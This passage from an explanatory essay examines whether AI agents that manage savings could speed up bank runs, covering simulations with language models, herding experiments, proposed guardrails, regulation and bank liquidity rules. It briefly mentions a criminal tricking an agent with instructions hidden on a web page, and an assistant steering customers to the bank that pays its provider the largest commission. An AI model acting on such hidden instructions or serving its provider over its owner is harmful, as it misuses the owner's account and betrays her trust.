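Agents could also weaken a bank more slowly, by cutting its profits. Suppose the invented bank earns 3.5 percent on its $88bn of loans and bonds, many of which date from years when rates were low, and 4 percent on its $20bn of cash. That brings in $3.88bn a year. Its staff, branches and computers cost $2bn. If it pays an average of 0.5 percent on its deposits, its profit is $1.38bn. If agents push that average to 2.5 percent, it loses $620 million a year.

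At that rate its $8bn of equity would last almost thirteen years. In the meantime borrowers would repay old loans and the bank could lend the money again at higher rates, so it might well recover. But long before then, an uninsured depositor can read in the quarterly accounts that the bank has started to lose money, and she knows that other large depositors can read this too. Depositors' search for higher interest has then given them a reason to fear for their money.

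Banks with many old, low-rate loans are the most exposed, because they cannot quickly raise their income. Such a bank is sound only if its customers keep accepting low interest. Neither an AI agent nor its owner has a reason to consider this when the agent moves a few thousand dollars of insured savings for a better rate.

### Will customers use agents to move?

The gap between 0.1 and 4.5 percent is the best evidence for inertia. Americans could open a high-interest account online long before Muse appeared, and many have not. Some have too little money for the higher rate to matter. Others have their wages paid into the old account and their bills paid from it, or trust the bank they know.

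An agent would take over tedious tasks such as comparing rates, filling in forms and redirecting bills. The customer would still have to set it up, give it access to her account and accept that it might make a mistake with her savings.

PYMNTS found that 37 percent of "AI power users" rely on AI as their main tool for managing money. This suggests that some customers would accept an agent, but it doesn't show how many other depositors would, because power users are the people keenest on the technology. Relying on AI to manage money may also mean asking a chatbot for a budget, which is very different from letting it transfer savings.

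If agents came switched on by default, inertia would keep them in use, because people who did nothing would leave them running. Inertia is therefore a good reason to expect a slow start, but not a reliable basis for predicting what would happen later.

Inertia matters least among the depositors who can cause a run. A company treasurer is paid to watch the company's cash, and the largest depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did not need an AI agent to prompt them to act in March 2023.

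### Would insured customers stay?

Insured households mostly left their deposits in place in 2023, and software that can look up the insurance rules in a second should be at least as likely to do the same. An agent whose only goal is to protect an insured owner from loss should leave the money alone when the bank is in trouble.

A cautious agent might move even insured deposits to avoid a delay in getting the money. The FDIC usually gives insured customers access by the next business day. After regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, the FDIC promised insured customers access by Monday morning. Even that delay would inconvenience a family whose rent is due on Saturday. If the bank has a 1 percent chance of failing this week, and a weekend without money would cost the family $200 in late fees and borrowing, the expected loss is $2. Hardly anyone would change banks to save $2, but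 an agent might, because it can do so in a few seconds.

Such small decisions could again give uninsured depositors a reason to run. If $40bn of the invented bank's deposits are uninsured, withdrawing all of them would not push it past the $52bn threshold. But if agents also withdrew more than $12bn of insured money, a fifth of the bank's $60bn in insured deposits, the slowest uninsured depositors could lose money. Uninsured depositors who expect this have a reason to withdraw quickly.

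Agents that seek higher interest could also leave their owners with less deposit insurance. Fintech Takes, a website about financial technology, contrasts a precise order, such as topping up a checking account whenever it falls below $100, with an order to maximise interest income, which an agent may interpret unpredictably. Suppose a customer has $150,000 at one bank and $200,000 at another, all of it insured. If her agent moves the $200,000 to the first bank because it pays slightly more interest, $100,000 of her savings is no longer insured.

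### Could agents spread money across banks?

The most hopeful objection to the warning is that agents could spread large deposits across banks, so that they are fully insured before any trouble starts. Somebody with $400,000 needs only two banks for full coverage. Few people bother to keep track of several accounts, but an agent could do it easily, and a fully insured depositor has much less reason to run.

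Banks also wouldn't necessarily lose deposits overall. If agents everywhere split large balances, the hypothetical bank would lose part of its biggest accounts but gain parts of other banks' biggest accounts. It could still hold $100bn in deposits, with far more of it insured. Some banks already use networks that split a large deposit among many member banks.

The plan works poorly for the largest customers. At Silicon Valley Bank, the FDIC's "top depositors" each had at least $49 million, and insuring that much at $250,000 per bank would take 196 banks. A company with $1 billion would need 4,000, nearly every insured bank in the country. Companies also tend to keep their money where they have credit lines and run their payroll, and an agent cannot easily split those up.

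The effect also depends on when the agent spreads the money. Doing so in a quiet month removes a reason to run. But an agent told to wait until a bank looks unsafe will move everything above $250,000 elsewhere at the first alarm, which for the bank is a run. The two instructions sound almost the same, and a customer would probably consider the second less trouble because it leaves her accounts alone until something happens.

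Company treasuries are therefore the main objection to the insurance argument. In *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure*, the consultancy Datos Insights expects treasury systems with automated liquidity management to react to algorithmic triggers. It also describes a possible "double-sided run", in which AI agents both generate the panic and withdraw the money. The article offers opinion without data, and it blames instant payments for the outflow from Silicon Valley Bank, although FDIC staff found that the money left mostly by wire. But it is right to look at treasury systems, because companies have the most to lose if a bank fails, even though households have the most to gain from switching.

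### Language models that play depositors

Experiments can partly answer whether AI agents would withdraw together, and researchers have run several with language models. In those closest to a bank run, the models play human depositors.

Rajan and Ruaño, both at Harvard College, simulated depositors who differ in risk tolerance and in how much they trust a bank's accounts over what other people say. At each step, a language model receives one depositor's information, decides whether she withdraws or stays, and can write a post for other depositors to read. A few depositors have very many connections and most have few, a pattern the researchers tuned using Twitter activity from March 2023. The bank pays withdrawals from its cash first and then sells assets at a discount, which raises its stress level, and depositors respond to that.

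They ran 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points, along with full simulations using the language model. With the bank's finances held fixed, more connections between its depositors made a wave of withdrawals more likely and faster. Trouble spread between banks less gradually. The second bank was fairly safe when the spillover rate, which governs how strongly information about one bank reaches the depositors of another, was below about 0.10, but its risk of failure rose sharply around that value. Shared depositors and social amplification could have a powerful combined effect even when each was weak alone.

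A scenario based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and an ordinary regional bank produced failures in the same order as in 2023, with far more withdrawals among uninsured depositors. This is a reasonable check, but the researchers had set up the scenario using data from the same crisis. They call the model a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast. The value of 0.10 is specific to their simulation, and a supervisor could not measure how close a real bank is to it.

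Sophia Kazinnik of Stanford University studied what a bank could say to stop a panic. For *Bank Run, Interrupted*, she gave Gemma, Google's open language model, the age, gender, income and education of many invented Americans and asked it to answer as each of them. In the scenario, another local bank, not the respondent's own, has had a run. A popular user posts that people should get their money out on Monday because deposits may get locked. Each respondent has some uninsured money and must decide whether to withdraw it.

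To check the model against people, Kazinnik put the same scenario to 1,200 Americans in March 2025. The *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”* lists eight versions, which she assigned at random, about 150 people to each. One group saw only the post. Others also heard that a friend had withdrawn money, or read an email from their bank, a text from someone they knew there, a headline quoting the president or the Federal Reserve's chairman, or an article about bank runs in the Great Depression. The last group saw a headline about mild November weather, to check whether extra text alone would change the answers.

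Direct, personal messages from the bank worked best when the bank gave strong reassurance and said explicitly that it would survive. They substantially reduced the share of respondents who intended to withdraw. The effect might be smaller in a crisis, because survey intentions are easier to change than decisions about real savings.

Kazinnik then fed the results into a simulated network of 600 depositors with about eight neighbours each. In every round, a depositor who has not yet paid attention has a 40 percent chance of doing so. Her neighbours then influence her according to the rule

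logit(new belief) = logit(old belief) + γs,

where the belief is her estimate, between 0 and 1, that she should get out, s is the share of her neighbours who have withdrawn, and logit(b) means ln(b/(1 − b)). The strength of peer influence, γ, rises to 1 over the first few rounds. Take a depositor who is undecided, with a belief of 0.5. If two of her eight neighbours have withdrawn, s is 0.25 and her belief rises to 0.562. The average depositor withdraws above 0.56, so two neighbours are just enough.

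Some of these numbers would clearly change with real AI agents. A depositor with a 40 percent chance of noticing in each round takes two and a half rounds on average to notice, while an agent watching a news feed would notice in the first round. But nobody knows what γ would be for an agent, or whether its neighbours would influence it at all.

This is the main limit of both studies. One of Gemma's invented depositors explained, "That tweet scared me and I don't trust the bank's email." Gemma wrote this because Kazinnik had asked it to answer as a person would. The job of an agent managing her account would be to check whether the post is true and whether the money is insured, then follow its owner's instructions. It could be slower to withdraw the money than she would be, or much quicker.

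Rajan and Ruaño likewise tested their model's depositors against a laboratory experiment with people, and they reject changes that make the model less like those people. Imitating human depositors more closely makes such a model better evidence about human runs, but not about software that acts for those humans.

Some human respondents gave reasons that an agent might not share. One planned to stay because they expected the FDIC to cover even uninsured money, saying "they almost always make it right". An agent could read the $250,000 limit literally and withdraw, or it could study the rescues of 2023 and decide to stay, perhaps depending on a sentence in its instructions.

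### Language models that decide for themselves

In other experiments, researchers ask a model to make the best decision it can, which is closer to what an agent would do. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, repeated a classic herding test, using language models in place of financial professionals. In this type of test, each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier traders did.

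The models followed their own hints 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals, according to figures that Nagaraj and Lee cite. The models ignored their hints and copied earlier trades, a pattern called an information cascade, in at most 9 percent of their decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. This is the strongest experimental evidence against the idea that AI agents naturally herd.

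The models did herd when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit, and herding is sometimes the sensible choice. Suppose every hint is right seven times out of ten, and two traders have bought on favourable hints. A third trader with an unfavourable hint should still buy if the price hasn't moved, because two favourable hints and one unfavourable one leave a 70 percent chance that the asset is worth buying. The models had also picked up some human biases, so they didn't act on calculation alone.

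In this game, the asset is worth the same whatever the other traders do, so copying them helps a trader only if they know something the trader doesn't. A bank deposit, by contrast, becomes less safe as other people withdraw. An agent that ignores the crowd may therefore trade better than a human but do worse at protecting an uninsured deposit. An agent that understands this difference would pay attention to the crowd in a run.

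Results from simulated markets are also less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language-model traders, found that the traders could produce many kinds of market behaviour and that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form. Nagaraj and Lee add that using a variety of models does not prevent agents from moving together when they do so by reacting to one another.

Anand and colleagues tested models in a game in which the others' withdrawals do matter. Thirty investors in a fund each decide whether to redeem, meaning take their money out now, or stay. Twenty more always stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays

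2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number of others who redeem. The 1.25 reflects a fire sale: the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out $1. The table shows what staying pays for three values of θ.

| Others who redeem | Weak fund (θ = 0.45) | Middling fund (θ = 0.6) | Strong fund (θ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
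| 10 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.05 |

An investor should leave the weak fund and stay in the strong one, whatever other investors do. She should stay in the middling fund if she expects fewer than 20 others to leave, so, like the depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model, she has to guess what the others will do.

The researchers used DeepSeek's R1 model for all thirty investors, with a separate request for each. All thirty redeemed when the fund was weak, and none did when it was strong. In between, some redeemed and others stayed because they had different expectations of what the other investors would do. Their arithmetic was correct, and at θ = 0.6 they calculated in their written reasoning that the tipping point was 20. Those who expected the others to stay also stayed, while those who expected the others to play safe, or thought either choice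 equally likely, redeemed.

The investors behaved much more uniformly when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true value. They all adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming if the estimate fell below a certain level. When the estimates were very accurate, the share who redeemed dropped from nearly everyone to nearly no one around a single value of θ. Real agents would probably also form slightly different estimates of a bank's health, but the prompt told each investor how the others' estimates were produced, which a customer's agent would not know.

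The wording of the prompt also affected the models' choices. When the researchers removed every mention of funds and money and offered only "Action A" and "Action B", fewer of the models chose the equivalent of redeeming. The researchers suspect that training makes models more cautious when a question is about money. If so, an agent that manages savings could be quick to withdraw them even without instructions to be cautious.

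Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an older kind of AI that learns by trial and error and is already used by trading firms. These investors practised for 500,000 rounds in a version where θ is the chance that the fund pays out. Most of them still redeemed when the fund had an 80 percent chance of success, although staying was the better choice on average whatever the others did. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' own summary, likens this pattern to a bank run. Each time a fund failed, the algorithm cut its estimate of what staying was worth by a tenth. Once that estimate fell below the certain payment of 1, the algorithm redeemed, and because it experimented less and less, it rarely corrected the estimate.

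Muse and similar assistants are language models, so the calmer results, which came from a language model, seem more relevant to them. But those results come from a single model, released in 2025, playing a game in which the fund, unlike a bank, can always pay everyone who asks. In a version where the fund could run out of money, the algorithms were even quicker to withdraw, redeeming until the chance of success reached about 95 percent instead of 85. The researchers did not test language models in that version.

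## Who could set limits on the agents, and which limits?

People can influence how readily an AI agent withdraws its owner's money by changing its instructions or what the bank lets it do. In Milan, Barr called for four guardrails, which Charles quotes as "strict authentication, explicit consent verification for specific actions, technical controls limiting agent capabilities", and constraints based on both rules and values. Barr proposed them to deal with agents that banks could not identify, not to prevent bank runs. Guardrails that keep out thieves may have no effect on a run, because the agents in a run are doing what their owners asked.

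Suppose a dentist has $400,000 in her own name at the invented bank, $150,000 of it uninsured. She has told her agent to move the $150,000 to her savings account at a second bank if the invented bank looks unsafe.

### Barr's guardrails and the dentist's transfer

Strict authentication would require the bank to confirm that an order comes from the dentist's own agent. She could register the agent with the bank, which would then accept only orders signed with that agent's digital key. The company providing the agent would have to store the key where nobody could copy it. This would stop a criminal who had stolen only her password from sending the $150,000, but it would delay her own agent by only a fraction of a second. Authentication might even make runs faster, because a bank that can recognise genuine agents has less reason to block them.

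A register would at least give the bank some warning. Phillips points out that when a customer connects outside software to her account, the bank sees only that she has connected a third-party service. It may not know that the service is an AI agent, or what she has told it to do. With a register, the invented bank could find out that agents have access to, say, $30bn of its deposits. It still wouldn't know how many of those agents had been told to move money out, so Phillips thinks it would have to assume that all $30bn could be withdrawn.

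Consent for specific actions could mean two things. The dentist might agree in March that her agent may send up to $150,000 to her own account at the second bank on any day it judges the first one unsafe. This would stop the agent from paying a stranger or emptying the account, but it would not slow a run. Alternatively, the bank could message her phone on the day of the transfer and ask her to approve it. If she was treating a patient, the money would stay until her next break.

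That message would also alarm people. If 100,000 customers learned at once that their agents had rated the bank unsafe, many who would otherwise have missed the news might approve the transfer and warn their friends. The bank could use the same message to tell each customer how much of their money is insured. In Kazinnik's survey experiment, direct reassurance from the bank persuaded some people to leave their money there.

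Technical controls are limits that the bank enforces on its own computers, where the agent cannot override them. The bank could give the dentist's agent read-only access, let it pay only accounts she has paid before, or cap its transfers at $25,000 a day. With that cap, moving $150,000 would take six days.

A cap would have the most direct effect on a run because it slows a properly authorised agent as much as a thief's. But if the dentist's fears were justified and the bank failed after three days, half of her uninsured money would still be there. A cap that low would also be unworkable for a company that has to pay $2 million in wages on Friday, and companies hold most of the money that agents could move quickly.

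Rules and values would govern how the agent itself decides. A rule might forbid it to move insured money because of news about a bank's safety. The agent's provider could enforce this with ordinary software that checks each order before it goes out. A value, such as scepticism about alarming claims, is more general, and the provider would have to train the model to apply it where no rule applies. If somebody posted a fake statement from a regulator, either a rule to check the regulator's website or trained scepticism could stop the dentist's agent from acting on it. This would also benefit the dentist, since she doesn't want to change banks over a hoax.

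Limits are harder to set when the bad news about a bank is true. If $80bn leaves the invented bank before the dentist's money does, those who stay can get 65 cents on the dollar, so her uninsured $150,000 is worth $97,500. An agent that held back out of concern for the bank could therefore cost her $52,500, and she would do better with one that didn't. A provider that trained its agents to hold back would lose customers to competitors that didn't. The restraint could work only if all providers accepted it, which would probably take a law.

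Even a sensible common rule could make agents withdraw money at the same time. If every provider told its agents to ignore rumours until a regulator confirmed them, fewer runs would start by mistake. But when a regulator did confirm one, all the agents would act together.

### Who has power over the companies that provide agents

Federal regulators can tell a bank how to authenticate agents, when to ask for consent and what limits to enforce. They have much less power over the company that trains the dentist's agent and writes its default instructions. Phillips considered two laws that might seem to cover such a company and concluded that neither was likely to work.

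One possible source of limits is the law on deposit brokers, firms that place other people's money with banks, often in insured portions at whichever banks pay most. Regulators distrust these deposits because they tend to leave when a better rate appears, and because failing banks have used them to keep growing. Well-capitalised banks may accept them without limit, banks with somewhat less capital need the FDIC's permission, and the weakest banks cannot accept them.

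Phillips thinks that an agent with full control of a customer's accounts would be much like a deposit broker, but it may not meet the legal definition. The statute excludes an agent whose primary purpose is something other than placing money with banks, and a general assistant such as Muse also shops and sends emails. The law also regulates the banks that take brokered deposits, not the brokers. This made sense when brokers placed the money with banks themselves, because the banks knew the deposits were brokered. When the dentist's agent moves money from one of her accounts to another, the second bank may see only an ordinary customer making a deposit.

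Classifying agents as brokers would do little to stop a run, because the restrictions on brokered deposits apply to weak banks taking in money. People fleeing a troubled bank usually choose a strong one, which can accept brokered deposits without limit. The classification would be more useful against switching in search of higher rates, since a weak bank could not attract agents from all over the country by raising its interest rate.

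The other law Phillips examined, the Bank Service Company Act, lets regulators oversee certain companies that banks own or that provide services to banks. If the invented bank hired an AI company to build an agent for its app, regulators could examine that work. If the dentist subscribed to the same company's agent herself, the act would not apply, because the company would be serving her rather than the bank. Phillips adds that a contract with a bank for one service would probably not bring the rest of the company's business under the act.

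He would prefer to regulate the agents themselves, but describes the authority to do so as "nonexistent". That may be slightly too strong, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects customers of financial companies, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It might pursue a provider that advertised its agent as safe and then let it lose people's savings. But an agent that moves its owner's money out of a failing bank has not harmed its owner, even if it helped cause the failure. House Republicans have also introduced a bill to change the bureau's funding, rulemaking, supervision and enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026).

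The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. To qualify, a company generally has to get at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85 percent of its assets in them. Meta, which makes nearly all its money from advertising, would fall far short, but a start-up that offered only an agent for managing savings might qualify.

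Later changes have not closed the gap that Phillips described. The day after Barr's speech, the FDIC proposed a rule for eligible banks with less than $10bn in assets, covering deposit programmes for trusts and retirement plans. PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026) reports that the rule would treat fees linked to the volume of deposits or the number of accounts opened as payments for bringing in deposits. If regulators applied the same test to AI agents, it would cover a provider that banks paid for each new account but not one that charged its users a monthly subscription, even though the second provider's agents could move just as much money.

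Congress has mostly asked about identity. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, lawmakers pressed the stablecoin company Circle on the identity controls needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that agents need programmable payment networks that operate around the clock. Better identity controls would help prevent theft, but networks that never close would let authorised agents withdraw all of a bank's deposits over a weekend.

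Foster, the representative who raised the risk of agent-driven runs in June, has since drafted a bill on financial oversight. PYMNTS's *Financial Oversight Draft Bill Gets Early Start on Democrats’ AI Agenda* (2026) describes it as an early part of the AI programme Democrats are preparing for January, when they take control of Congress. A new law could give the FDIC direct authority over agents that move deposits. The FDIC could then require agents to identify themselves to banks, or forbid them to move savings without asking their owners. Any such bill would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

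### The rules on data, theft and models

A consumer's right to share her bank data comes from section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. In 2024 the CFPB issued a rule requiring banks to pass a customer's data to companies she had authorised, free of charge. Banks sued, and the bureau decided to rewrite the rule. In October 2025 a federal court barred the bureau from enforcing the original version during the rewrite.

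The rewrite was still unfinished in August 2026, when the Trump administration was reviewing the bureau's proposal before its release, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite* (2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on charging outside companies for access. Experts quoted in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expected either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on the fees.

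Fees could discourage agents from checking accounts often. If a bank charged one cent per request, an assistant that checked the dentist's balance every minute would cost $14.40 a day, while one that checked every morning would cost one cent. But an agent can learn from the news that her bank is in trouble, without checking her balance. Fees would therefore hinder budgeting tools and rate comparison more than they would hinder a run.

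Even the 2024 rule gave customers a right to share information but no right to have outside software send payments. That information included the details needed to start a payment, so a second bank could use it to help collect money by direct debit. Section 1033 covers only consumers, so neither the 2024 rule nor its replacement would determine whether a company's agent can send $30 million through a treasury system.

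Regulation E is the main protection against theft from a consumer's account. If a thief steals the dentist's password and she reports it within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, and possibly more if she doesn't report a stolen payment on her statement for over 60 days. The bank bears the rest. The rule mostly excludes wire transfers, which people would often use to move a sum like $150,000.

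AI agents make it harder to decide which transfers are unauthorised. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone else starts it without the customer's authority and she gets no benefit from it. If she gave that person her card or code, the transfer generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. The rule was written with people in mind. Suppose the dentist gives her agent her password and it sends $5,000 to the wrong person. The bank could argue that she gave the agent access and must accept the result. She could reply that she never authorised that payment. Her case would be stronger if a criminal had tricked the agent with instructions hidden on a web page, because the criminal would in effect have stolen the use of her account.

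Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Until courts or regulators decide, a bank that gives an agent access to accounts cannot be sure which of the agent's mistakes the bank will have to pay for.

None of this gives a bank a reason under Regulation E to slow a run. When the dentist's agent moves $150,000 to her own account elsewhere, she still has the money, so there is nothing to refund. Regulation E doesn't cover companies. Under state commercial law, a bank that follows a reasonable security procedure agreed with the company can usually treat the order as valid, even if an impostor sent it.

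Regulators also tell banks how to manage the risk that their own models are wrong. Guidance from 2011 asked banks to document each model, have it tested by people who did not build it, and keep checking its results. A 2026 revision reportedly leaves out generative AI. A bank that offers customers an agent built on a language model would still have to run its business safely, but would have less specific guidance on how to test that agent. The omission matters little for outside agents such as the dentist's assistant, because the guidance covers only models that a bank uses.

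Senior officials have also been keen for banks to adopt AI. Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, said that AI would become "a force multiplier for the financial system" in a speech reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet as *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026).

### Should banks let outside agents in?

The large banks that restricted outside agents in October had a good argument about fraud. Speakers at an American Banker conference in June said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. A bank that let agents log in with customers' passwords would have to ignore some of the signs that help it spot theft.

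Liability for fraud gives banks another reason to refuse agents access. Suppose an agent finds each customer an extra four percentage points of interest on $10,000, or $400 a year. If thieves posing as agents stole $10,000 from fewer than one in 25 customers each year, customers as a group would still gain more than was stolen. But the customers would get the interest, while the bank would have to refund much of the stolen money and would also lose cheap deposits. Banks would have less reason to refuse access if agent providers had to share the cost of fraud.

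Customers have a strong case for letting agents seek higher returns and lower fees. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, calls the trouble of switching banks the "silent protector of banking relationships". He cites the bank analyst Tom Brown, who imagines telling an agent to maximise the return on cash above $10,000 while keeping it insured and fees low. Brown thinks such an agent could switch banks for as little as an extra 0.05 percentage points, or $5 a year on $10,000. Keeping the cash insured would also give the customer less reason to join a bank run.

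Banks faced this kind of competition in the 1970s, when federal rules capped the interest they could pay. Hedges writes that Merrill Lynch's Cash Management Account, which paid market rates, drew more than $200bn of cheap deposits out of banks within five years. In 1982 Congress let banks offer competing accounts, and they kept their customers by paying more. Hedges counts this as a victory for the banks, but hundreds of savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s, partly because they had to pay market rates on deposits while their old mortgages still earned low rates.

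Access does not guarantee that customers will get the best rate, either. Hedges argues that the agent "does not work for the consumer", because the AI company behind it wants her data and loyalty. An assistant could recommend the bank that pays its provider the largest commission. He thinks customers would be suspicious of a bank's own agent for similar reasons. He would prefer banks to help customers control which data an AI company receives. His worry about AI companies is reasonable, though an agent that found 4 percent when the best rate was 4.5 percent would still leave most savers much better off.

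The risk of fraud justifies blocking agents that use a customer's password, but it is a weaker reason to refuse an agent that identifies itself, uses a separate channel and has a limit set by the bank. A ban may even make it harder for a bank to see what agents are doing, since customers who want one badly enough will give it their passwords. Many customers might welcome extra checks, such as a request to approve each large transfer, which could also be safer. In Visa research that Hedges cites, half of consumers feared that an agent would make decisions without them.

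Phillips thought it impractical to expect banks to stop the risk of runs on their own, because letting customers use agents could give a bank a competitive advantage. The largest banks have since restricted agents, at least for now, but some smaller ones are allowing them, as he expected.

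## Could banks and the Federal Reserve respond within minutes?

If agents do move deposits in a run, the bank has to find cash as fast as they withdraw it. If $52bn left the invented bank steadily over ten minutes, its $20bn would last less than four. Its managers would barely have time to confer, so the bank would have to rely almost entirely on the cash it already held and what it could borrow with a single request.

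### The liquidity coverage ratio

The main American rule on how much cash a large bank must keep ready is the liquidity coverage ratio. Regulators published it in 2014, and the Federal Register's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio* (2014) describes it as a way to help large, internationally active banks absorb a shock. The formula is

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows over the next 30 days,

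and the result must be at least 100 percent. High-quality liquid assets are mainly balances at the Federal Reserve, government bonds and some other securities that are easy to sell.

Regulators can't know how much money will leave a bank in the next 30 days, so they chose a percentage for each kind of deposit. The federal rule, *§ 249.32 Outflow amounts* (eCFR), assumes that 3 percent of "stable" retail deposits and 10 percent of most other retail deposits will leave. A stable deposit is fully insured and belongs to a customer who uses the account for payments or has other business with the bank. The rates for companies are higher. For company accounts that are not fully insured, the rule assumes 25 percent if the company uses the account for wages and other routine payments, and 40 percent in most other cases.

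The bank may subtract money it expects to receive, such as loan repayments, but only up to 75 percent of the outflows, according to eCFR's *Total Net Cash Outflow*. The table applies the rates to the invented bank and leaves out incoming money for simplicity.

| Deposits at the invented bank | Amount | Assumed to leave in 30 days | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households, stable | $60bn | 3% | $1.8bn |
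| Households, not fully insured | $10bn | 10% | $1.0bn |
| Companies, accounts for routine payments | $10bn | 25% | $2.5bn |
| Companies, other accounts | $20bn | 40% | $8.0bn |
| Total | $100bn | | $13.3bn |

With $20bn of cash, the bank has a ratio of 150 percent and passes comfortably. But if agents move $24bn of the companies' $30bn in an hour, the cash runs out after 50 minutes. The rule assumed that only $10.5bn of the companies' money would leave, over a month. Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked for a quarter of its deposits in a day.

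The ratio is also a poor guide to how quickly a bank can pay. In *Efficient and Effective Central Banking* (2026), a speech given six months before Milan, Barr notes that the rule treats central bank balances and Treasury bonds the same. If the invented bank held $10bn of each, its ratio would still be 150 percent, but it could pay out only $10bn before it had to sell the bonds or borrow against them, either of which would be hard at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

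Banks may also hesitate to spend the cash that the rule makes them hold. If companies withdrew a little over $11bn from the invented bank's accounts with the 40 percent rate, its ratio would fall below 100 percent while it still had almost $9bn of cash. It could keep paying depositors, but it would have to tell its regulator, and if the shortfall lasted three business days it would normally have to submit a plan to fix it. Orrick reports that Bowman said banks are so reluctant to fall below the minimum that the ratio becomes an "isolated, unusable buffer" in a crisis. Barr disagreed, saying that in his experience banks did use their liquid assets in 2023, although he was open to technical changes that would ease their fears. In a ten-minute run, a bank would have little choice but to spend the cash, because refusing to pay depositors is worse than missing the ratio.

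Many banks do not have to meet the ratio. Silicon Valley Bank was exempt in 2023, and the hypothetical bank, with $108bn of assets funded mainly by ordinary deposits, would probably be exempt too. The smaller banks that allow AI agents are even less likely to be covered.

### How the discount window lends

A bank that wants to borrow at the discount window first signs legal agreements with one of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, then pledges collateral. It can transfer securities electronically, but pledging loans takes more work. The bank has to send a list of the loans with details of each borrower, and the Reserve Bank has to check that it would have a valid claim on them if the bank failed. Many banks have already pledged their mortgages to a Federal Home Loan Bank, which would have to give up its claim first because the same mortgage cannot fully secure two loans.

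Next the Reserve Bank estimates what each asset offered as collateral would sell for, and lends less than that to protect itself if the price falls. This deduction, called a haircut, is small for short-term government bonds and larger for business loans that are rarely sold. Banks typically update their lists of pledged loans every month.

After that, the bank asks for an amount, and the Reserve Bank adds it to the bank's account. Banks in sound condition pay the normal rate and can borrow for up to 90 days. Weaker banks pay more and face closer scrutiny. The Reserve Bank can also refuse, so even a well-prepared bank needs approval from an official who may have seen the same alarming news as its depositors.

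The Federal Reserve lends through its discount window on business days. A bank that needs money only overnight can wait until evening to receive it, but in a run it would have to ask for the money immediately. If the run began on a Saturday, officials would probably have to open the window specially.

The Federal Reserve also provides one kind of credit within seconds. During the day, a sound bank can overdraw its account at the Federal Reserve, up to a limit, as long as it covers the overdraft by the evening. This could let a bank that has run out of cash keep making payments until a discount window loan arrives. Barr has suggested reviewing these daylight overdrafts to see whether banks could make better use of them. However, a Reserve Bank can cut the limit of a bank it thinks is in trouble, so this credit would be least dependable during a run.

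### What pledging in advance changes

Suppose the invented bank has pledged $50bn of its loans to the Reserve Bank, which will lend 80 cents on the dollar against them. The bank can then borrow $40bn. With its $20bn of cash, it can pay out $60bn without selling anything, which is more than the $52bn of withdrawals at which a fire sale would begin to hurt the depositors who stay.

After paying out $60bn, the bank owes $40bn to its remaining depositors and $40bn to the Federal Reserve. It still owns $88bn of loans and bonds, so its $8bn of equity is intact. If it had sold assets instead of borrowing, the remaining depositors would get 95 cents on the dollar.

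For the first few minutes, borrowing at 80 cents on the dollar would raise the same amount as selling at that price. The bank could pay out $90.4bn by either pledging or selling everything it owned. But if it borrowed, it would get its loans back after repaying the Federal Reserve, so it could also pay the last $9.6bn in full, though those customers might have to wait.

If the bank paid 4.5 percent on $40bn of borrowed money, with its other income and expenses as in the earlier example, it would lose about $900 million a year. It could survive that for a while, but it would need to win back depositors or find a buyer.

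A secured loan can also increase the losses of uninsured depositors who stay and of the FDIC's insurance fund if the bank's loans turn out to be bad. By then, the customers who left early have been paid in full, and the Federal Reserve holds the best collateral. Advance pledging therefore protects a sound bank much better than an insolvent one, and a Reserve Bank could do little in ten minutes to find out which it was lending to.

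Pledging can also be wasted if managers wait too long to borrow. Bowman told a conference in March 2026 that markets treat any use of the discount window as a sign of weakness, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform*. Bankers call this stigma. The Federal Reserve publishes only totals each week, but analysts use them to try to work out who has borrowed, and AI agents could do the same. In the ten-minute run, the bank runs out of cash if its treasurer spends four minutes worrying about how a loan will look.

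A bank and its Reserve Bank could agree beforehand that a loan starts automatically when the bank's cash falls below a set amount. That would remove the hesitation on both sides, but it would also require the Federal Reserve to lend before anyone had looked at the bank's condition, which a central bank has good reasons to avoid.

### What regulators have changed since 2023

After the bank failures of March 2023, the agencies issued guidance urging banks to arrange emergency borrowing in advance and test it. Unlike a rule, the guidance was not binding, but many banks followed it. Barr said in May 2026 that banks had since increased the collateral they pledge at the Fed's discount window by more than $1 trillion. He expected them to become less careful as memories of the failures faded.

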